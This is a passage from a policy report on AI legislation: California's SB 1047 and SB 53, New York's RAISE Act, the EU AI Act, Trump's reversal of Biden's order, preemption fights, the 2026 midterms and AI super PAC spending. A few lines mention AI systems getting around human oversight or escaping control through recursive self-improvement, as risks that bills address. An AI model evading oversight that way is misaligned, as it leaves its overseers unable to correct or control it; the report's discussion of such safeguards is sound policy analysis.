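A cultural shift would be more lasting. Adults under 30 are more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60, and worry could spread as they make up more of the electorate. But generational replacement takes decades, which is too slow if the point of no return comes in the 2030s. Young people may also grow used to AI, as they did to social media.

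To react to AI policy, people have to know what it is, and that is currently difficult in the United States. Someone in California may hear in the same month that her state has regulated AI and that the federal government has deregulated it, so she can't easily tell whether she is getting more regulation or less.

### How long AI laws have taken

A few laws on advanced AI have now gone from proposal to compliance deadline, and the time this took varies widely.

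| Law | Proposed | Outcome | Main duties apply | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | Adopted May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
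| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | Adopted May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Both chambers passed it within seven months of its introduction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost, even when they were used for harmless things. He asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative.

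Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the experts reported in June 2025, he added duties for the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Those duties became binding less than six months after he added them, which is very quick for legislation.

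SB 53 moved quickly, partly because much of the work had already been done on SB 1047 and partly because the new bill required less. SB 53 makes companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but it drops SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. In terms of this report's model, California closed part of the gap 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

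New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The original bill would have taken effect ninety days after she signed it, but the revised version takes effect on January 1, 2027, more than a year after her signature.

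The EU took far longer, more than three years, to pass a much broader law. The longest delay has been to the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their makers originally had until August 2026 to comply, or August 2027 if the AI was part of a product such as a lift or a medical device. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates, mainly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement took effect eight months later, on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

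These figures don't measure the full lag, which starts when opinion changes. American worry about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, and the duties in SB 53 began nearly two and a half years later, in January 2026. Calling that gap a lag assumes that the change in opinion contributed to the law. Legislators were also listening to researchers who had been warning about catastrophic risks, and might have acted anyway. In the EU, the Commission proposed the AI Act well before ChatGPT made most Europeans think about AI.

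The estimate of two and a half years is also based on a bill that passed, in one of the fastest states, which is home to many of the companies concerned and had an earlier failed bill to build on. Most AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 did not become law that year, and for those that never do, the lag is indefinite. Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier AI, so Americans who wanted national safety rules in the summer of 2023 have been waiting for more than three years.

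## Did elections change US federal AI policy?

The 2024 election quickly changed federal AI policy, although few people seem to have voted with AI in mind. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of his inauguration. He could do this without Congress because the policy was an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that any later president can cancel. The 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of Congress, but Trump can still veto bills, so the results will probably change what the government investigates well before they change the law.

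### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Much of it directed agencies to study a problem or write guidance, but one part applied directly to developers. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the training run, its protections against theft of the model, and the model's safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

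The order didn't stop developers from training or releasing a model, even after they reported an alarming test result. The reporting threshold was also so high that probably no model had crossed it when Biden signed the order. By outside estimates, the first to cross it was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the reporting requirement ended.

Congress was also working on AI in 2023, and got less done. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums for senators, and the guests included technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who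 had asked him to hold public hearings, think the secrecy contributed to the failure because voters never learned what the proposals were. Democrats also no longer controlled the House. They had held both chambers and the White House until five weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

### What Trump undid in a day

Trump promised in December 2023 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and the Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". On January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden issued the order, Trump revoked it in a single document that also revoked 77 other Biden actions.

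Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal, and produce a plan within 180 days. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. The plan also kept part of Biden's approach, calling for the government to continue testing the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with making biological weapons.

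How much of the earlier policy survived depended largely on its legal form.

| Policy | Legal form | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large training runs | Executive order | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | White House budget office memo | A new memo in April 2025 kept many of them, including testing before use |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within the Commerce Department | Still exists, after two changes of name |
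| Voluntary federal guidelines on AI risk | Required by a 2021 statute | Still exist, though the Action Plan called for edits |
| State AI laws | State statute | Unaffected by the revocation |

The institute tests advanced models, partly through voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name fits an order of September 29, 2026, in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name* that the order left the existing legal definitions unchanged. A president can't change definitions set by statute, though he can rename an office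 that Congress didn't create by law.

Congress included the National AI Initiative Act in the 2021 defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill in the last weeks of his first term, for reasons unrelated to AI, and both chambers overrode him. The act required the government to write the risk guidelines, and that requirement has remained in place through two changes of president.

A president can issue an executive order quickly because it doesn't need Congress's approval, and a successor can revoke it quickly for the same reason. The White House changed parties at each of the last three presidential elections, so a safety rule that exists only as an order might last four years, or much less if the president signs it late in the term. Companies know this, and a developer that expects a rule to disappear has little reason to build a testing team to comply with it.

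### Did voters ask for the reversal?

AI barely figured in the 2024 campaign. The moderators of the two presidential debates asked nothing about it, and Kamala Harris mentioned it only in passing, as a race America had to win. The Republican platform opened with twenty promises, none about AI, and covered the subject in two sentences further on, next to cryptocurrency and space. Someone who voted for Trump because of grocery prices was also voting to end the reporting requirement, probably without knowing it existed.

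Polls before and after the election found large majorities willing to see AI develop more slowly, so the reversal of Biden's order moved policy away from what most people told pollsters they wanted. The election still caused the reversal, since Harris had helped promote the order and would very likely have kept it.

Partisanship is the simplest explanation for Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order. He revoked orders on climate, immigration and much else at the same time, so he hardly needed a separate reason for this one. Donors and their allies more plausibly shaped later policy than the revocation itself. Several wealthy technology investors backed Trump in the summer of 2024, but he had promised to cancel the order months before most of them endorsed him. His largest donor, Elon Musk, had supported California's SB 1047, which was stricter than anything in Biden's order. David Sacks, one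 of Trump's fundraisers, became his adviser on AI and helped to write the later Action Plan.

The administration most often cites competition with China as its reason. That helps explain why the new policy favoured speed, but not why the policy changed when it did, because China was just as much a rival when Biden signed the order. Biden responded differently to the same rivalry, by restricting exports of advanced chips. A president who wanted to regulate AI could also have cited China, for instance to make companies protect their models from Chinese spies.

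### The fight over state laws

With the federal rules gone, the remaining obligations on developers came from the states, and Republicans in Washington then tried to block those too. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters in the Senate weakened the moratorium, first by tying it to federal broadband money and then by offering to halve its length. Seventeen Republican governors, child-safety groups, and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices asked for its removal. On July 1 the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

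That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and it was clear he would lose. Still, officeholders changed course without an election. The most important pressure seems to have come from other elected officials, who didn't want to lose their own powers, and from organised groups. There is little sign of widespread anger among voters.

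Republican leaders tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. This attempt also failed. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

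Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 went ahead. By June, Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

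The threat may have made some legislators more cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do had become law. But this pattern began before Trump's order. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, when Biden was president.

By mid-2026 some members of both parties were willing to trade preemption of state AI laws for federal safety rules. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of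 more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Their plans would also have to cover models they use only internally, including the chance that one gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

The draft would also have put CAISI into statute, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, which would have protected it from a president who wanted to close it. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group campaigning for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that it turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling.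 This objection is serious because models change every few months, and for three years only Congress could have responded to a new danger in how companies build them. Congress had not passed a law of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was offering to support laws on children's online safety, age checks and unauthorised digital copies of people if Congress blocked state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. In mid-September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the pre-election recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls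 on action*. Members went home to campaign without passing any.

### Testing returns without an election

Meanwhile the administration had moved partway back towards Biden's policy. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Under the framework that followed in August, the government asks companies to share powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In one respect this goes further than Biden's reporting requirement, because officials would see the model itself and not only the company's account of its tests. But companies can decline the request, whereas Biden's rule was compulsory.

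The public also can't check what was agreed. The White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Democrats were still asking for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

No election took place between Trump's two positions. He may have been adapting to worried voters before the midterms, which would be policy accommodation. But his officials had watched AI systems become much better at hacking and could have wanted early access to new models regardless of the polls. The secrecy counts slightly against the first explanation, because a president trying to reassure voters would normally want them to see what he had done.

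### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. By WilmerHale's count, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with the remaining races undecided. The new members take office in January 2027, so no law has changed yet. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. Traders feared both that Congress would slow AI down and that the industry's enormous spending would not pay off, so the election explains only part of the fall.

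AI mattered more in this election than in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much more. In NBC's exit poll, which Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is far above the 2% who named technology or AI unprompted in July, but voters in the exit poll were asked about the subject directly. When Pew also asked directly about issues in October, even foreign policy reached 57%. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters feared losing control of AI and how many feared a higher electricity bill. Smith judges that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that statewide and national victories rarely depend on a single issue.

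Politicians' beliefs about why people voted as they did may matter more than the actual reasons. In April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. In November AI became a central subject of the contest to lead the Senate's new majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the post, and *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) described AI regulation as a key part of his campaign. In a letter to both men, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked for a "day-one plan" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He called the next two years an audition before the presidential election and named AI safety as one of three priorities.

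Van Hollen responded with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the harm their products cause. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, adds that he wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, where it could let them escape human control. He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and deliver "comprehensive legislation" while keeping America at the forefront of innovation.

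Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen. O'Rourke (2026), a former Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that Schumer had so far failed to show the urgency the crisis demanded. Senators were choosing between the two men on every issue, so the vote doesn't show that they rejected Van Hollen's AI policies. But Schumer, who will decide which bills reach the Senate floor, has made fewer specific promises about AI than Van Hollen did. Two days after the election, he named protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres as his priority, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

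### What Congress can do before January 2029

Trump remains president until January 20, 2029, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI. Three days after the vote, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration. The effect of that opposition depends on which powers Congress uses.

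| Power | Votes needed | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | A majority of a committee | Resist demands for his own officials' testimony and papers |
| Rejecting nominees | A Senate majority | Appoint acting officials for a time |
| Conditions on agency budgets | A House majority and usually 60 senators | Veto, at the risk of closing agencies |
| AI rules inside a must-pass bill | The same | Veto the whole bill |
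| A separate AI law | The same | Veto |
| Overriding a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | Nothing |

Hearings will come first. In October Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. They could only ask because they were in the minority, but as committee chairs they will be able to issue subpoenas. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Democrats could also demand the unpublished testing framework, though the administration might fight that in court for months. WilmerHale is already advising AI companies to review their dealings with the government and organize their documents before January. A hearing can't make a company delay a model, but executives may be more careful about what they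 release if they expect to explain it under oath.

Democrats could use their leverage in budget negotiations to seek funding for more testing staff at the former AI Safety Institute, or a ban on Justice Department spending to sue states over their AI laws. Such bans usually expire with the budget that contains them, so Congress would have to renew them every year.

Lasting rules require a statute, and Democrats don't have enough votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. They need four or five Republican senators to end debate on a bill, depending on the undecided seat. Overriding a veto would take 11 or 12 Republican senators and between 24 and 34 House Republicans, if every member votes. Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule by themselves, but that wouldn't help them override a veto. So Trump can probably block compulsory testing, new liability rules or a ban on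 recursive self-improvement as long as most of his party stays with him.

AI legislation is harder to veto when it is attached to a must-pass bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and a president who vetoes one over an AI provision also holds up military programmes. Democrats could add AI legislation to the defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption and some senators tried to do in 2026 with an AI exemption from antitrust law (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But both attempts show that either party's negotiators can insist on removing a controversial addition before the final vote. Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted in Claims Journal, still thinks AI legislation is much more likely than people expect, partly because a crisis could win over enough Republicans.

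The parties could also make a deal. Trump needs Democratic votes to stop states from regulating AI, and Democrats who want binding federal rules can't easily get them without his signature. A bill like the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give each side part of what it wants, and Trahan still plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models. But her colleagues disliked what they would have to concede in June, and they have more leverage now that Republicans can't preempt state laws on their own.

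Even a success would come late in Trump's term. The first defence bill that the new Congress writes would normally pass in December 2027. If the bill gave developers about a year to prepare, as New York's law did, their new duties would begin around the end of 2028, a few weeks before the next president takes office. That president could not revoke the duties by executive order, but would choose the officials who enforce them.

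## Can industry money outweigh voters?

Industry money can outweigh voters on issues few of them follow, but it loses much of its influence once an issue becomes a public fight. Political scientists found this pattern in other policy areas, and the 2026 midterms roughly fit it. Super PACs with money from AI executives and investors spent about $79 million on congressional races, yet the largest donors still don't have the federal law they wanted. Companies also influence the wording of bills, which costs less and attracts far less attention.

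### Do the rich get their way?

The best-known evidence that ordinary voters have little influence on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. Gilens and Page checked whether the government made each change within four years and compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of "affluent" people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

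Taken separately, support from each of these groups made a change more likely. When Gilens and Page put all the groups into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income people's support almost disappeared. The table shows the model's predicted chance of a change depending on one group's view, when the other groups are neutral.

| Whose view | Mostly against the change | Mostly for it |
|---|---|---|
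| Middle-income people | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent people | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute. Individually, a business group had about as much influence as a membership group.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and middle-income people 87 times, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the government adopted 37% of the policy changes that only the affluent wanted,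 compared with 26% of those that only middle-income people wanted.

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) found a statistical problem in Gilens's related work, which looked only at policies where one income group's support exceeded another's by more than ten points.

| Support among poorer people | Adopted, where the affluent are keener | Adopted, where poorer people are keener | Adopted, both sets together |
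|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | – | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | – | 30% | 30% |

Within each set, policies with more support from poorer people pass more often, but that support seems to make no difference when the sets are combined. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Enns thinks the data can't settle whether all income groups have equal influence. But he found that policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for interest groups.

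The statistician Andrew Gelman wasn't sure this changes much. In a published exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”* (2026), he pointed out that policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do.

None of these studies covers the people who finance AI super PACs. The "affluent" household in the data earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, while Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, gave $25 million to a single political network. He plausibly has more influence than a household at that income, but these data can't show it.

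Policy is hard to change even with broad public support. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. If AI is similar, the large majorities who want it under human control have worse than even odds of getting any particular law within four years. But the industry's biggest donors face the same obstacles, because they also want a new law, one that would preempt state AI laws. So far Congress has passed neither federal preemption nor the human control that the public wants.

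### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules, which few voters follow, with fights over executive pay, which many resent. His main finding, stated in the concluding chapter, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Legislators gain little by studying the details of an obscure subject, so they tend to defer to company managers, who know the details well and can afford good lobbyists. Culpepper thinks managers get their influence from this deference and lobbying capacity, not from campaign donations. But when voters care about a subject, legislators have to consider how siding with managers will look at the next election.

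The political scientist Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, took a position. According to a summary in American Affairs, he also found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side. In the EU, *When and why does business lose* found that business often ends up worse off, since most proposals from the European Commission eventually become law. Companies could still protect themselves when a proposal caused little controversy or when the European Parliament did not have an equal say over it.

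Business can win even when an issue gets wide publicity. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) describes how Swiss companies lost a national vote on executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small family firms. He also argues that business has become more divided, and that governments can play companies off against one another.

AI policy now includes both kinds of politics. Proposed data centres are among the noisiest issues in local politics. But a safety law has to specify which models it covers, who chooses the auditor and how soon a company must report an incident, and hardly any voters will notice if an amendment changes "72 hours" to "15 days". If Culpepper is right, companies should have the most influence over details like these, although he did not study AI.

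### Two networks with AI money

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI super PAC networks, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

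Public First started months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced $20 million in February for a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them.

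The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some rules, such as protections for children online, and they disagree mainly about preemption. Each has one arm that supports Republican candidates and another that supports Democrats. People who make or finance AI models fund much of both networks, so a victory for "AI money" could be a victory for either side.

Published totals for industry money range from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions, mostly because they count different things. Super PACs report their donations and spending to the Federal Election Commission, while related nonprofits disclose much less. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports a total that Leading the Future announced in April, which included its affiliates. The largest total, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White,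 2026), also includes money from cryptocurrency companies.

| Amount | What it measures | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April they had raised | Axios |
| Over $75 million | What Leading the Future had raised by June, from federal filings | Michigan Public |
| $50.7 million | What both networks spent on primaries, from FEC records | Sledge |
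| $79 million | What AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | What crypto and AI interests spent together | White |

The best figure for the AI industry's spending on congressional campaigns is $79 million, from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This fits her estimate in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) that crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

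That is a lot of money for a new lobby but very little for an American election. The midterms cost nearly $12 billion, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026), so AI super PACs accounted for less than 1% of the total. Elon Musk alone spent about six times as much as they did, based on the estimate in The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). Musk has an AI company, but he also has rocket and car companies and strong views on immigration, so counting his spending as AI money would be misleading.

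### Where the money went

More than a quarter of the $79 million was spent on one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the 12th District. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, for a total of about $23 million. Sledge counted $21.3 million in FEC records. The two may have used different cut-off dates or counted affiliated groups differently, but the gap is too small to affect any conclusion.

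Bores finished second in the June primary, even though the network supporting him outspent the one opposing him by nearly two to one. Leading the Future kept one author of an AI law out of Congress but didn't get a friendlier nominee, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group didn't celebrate, and a critic named Calvin told Axios that its silence showed it knew it hadn't caused the defeat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). It may also have seen no advantage in advertising its role to people who dislike AI companies.

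After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Five days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

It spent the most on a competitive race in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. That race alone was about 6% of the $79 million, so the final share for contested races, though still small, must be somewhat higher than Sledge's 5%, either because more money arrived late or because he classified the race differently.

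### Why win rates prove little

Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which left out some of its own defeats. Committees that want to look powerful tend to quote win rates. A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC network that served as a model for the AI ones, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

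White shows that a committee can get a record like that by mostly backing favourites. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If it had chosen sides in those 18 by coin toss, its expected record would still have been 83 wins in 92 races, or 90%. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates.

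Counting dollars instead of races can also mislead. Soon after the election, White found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry had spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and that spending is almost no evidence of voters' views on AI.

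The national swing matters even more, and Graham might well have lost even if no data centres had been built. The Bench, a group that supports Democratic candidates, reported in *RE: Election Night 2026* that Democrats had won or were leading in 33 seats that Trump had carried by at least ten points. They also won a Senate race in Kansas, which hadn't elected a Democratic senator since before the Second World War. Republican-aligned outside groups spent $360 million more than liberal ones, according to International Business Times, but Republicans still lost several of the most expensive Senate races.

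The primaries are a better test because party labels can't decide them. *Election results*, White's election-night count, shows that crypto and AI super PACs had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But many of the candidates they supported were also favourites, and 28% of the money went to the losing side. Measuring the effect of the spending would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

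### Influence outside campaigns

Companies can influence laws by lobbying, even without winning elections. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent about $26 million. OpenAI spent less on lobbying in 2025 than Leading the Future spent on its losing campaign in South Carolina.

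Lobbyists often propose specific wording. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as *Time* reported the following June. The law that the EU eventually adopted does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI had asked for this, but other companies and some governments wanted it too.

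California's SB 1047 changed in a similar way. Anthropic wrote to legislators in July 2024 asking for amendments, and the legislators accepted several, including one that limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened. The companies understand AI systems better than legislators do, and some of their suggestions surely improve a bill, but a legislator without technical staff can't easily tell which ones.

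People also move between companies and government. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a White House adviser on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of a favour, but officials who have worked in the industry, or hope to, may find its arguments more intuitive than those of voters outside it. They are also the people most likely to understand the technology.

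Super PACs can influence legislators with money they never spend. A committee with $20 million can't run a large campaign against every member of Congress, but it can make many of them worry about being targeted. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had $31 million available in July. The group finished the election with just over $20 million, and its donors could quickly add more.

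Crypto companies have already tried to outweigh voters with campaign spending. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, claimed credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024. In July 2025 Congress passed the law the industry wanted on dollar-backed cryptocurrencies, with votes from 18 Democratic senators, some of whom may have remembered Brown's defeat. But Brown won in 2026 despite even heavier spending against him. White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their leverage from legislators' fear of them, and that legislators now have less reason to be afraid. Democrats who won while AI super PACs backed their opponents have even less reason.

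### Did the money change anything?

Industry money may have changed some votes in primaries, though not necessarily anyone's opinion of AI. In Texas, an arm of the Leading the Future network spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, only technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. If the advertisement helped him, the network gained a grateful candidate without a public argument about AI, which it might have lost.

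There is less evidence that the money influenced Congress as a whole. The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws a month before Leading the Future formed, and the attempt to put preemption into the defence bill failed a few months after it formed. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June 2026, after the network had spent millions in both parties' primaries. The network may have had more success discouraging legislators from introducing bills, but nobody has a good way to count bills that were never introduced.

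After the primaries, the networks retreated from contested races. Sledge reports that campaign finance and industry observers attribute this to public anger. Another explanation is that candidates in safe seats are reliable allies and inexpensive to support. Both could be true, and either way the networks were no longer using most of their money to influence which party controlled Congress.

The spending didn't create the backlash against AI. Most voters already wanted slower development in 2023, two years before Leading the Future began, and people were angry about their electricity bills regardless of the spending. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger over data centres for Democratic victories. But the money gave candidates an obvious target. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked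 AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won.

Many Democrats did something similar. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, costing about $60 million in total. From 2020 to 2024, Tech Oversight had found only two such advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. One new advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC. Shortly before the vote, Tech Oversight suggested that Democrats may have found a winning message, though its judgement calls for some caution because it campaigns against the large technology companies. Still, more than a hundred campaigns chose this message, and campaigns usually test a message before they spend heavily on it.

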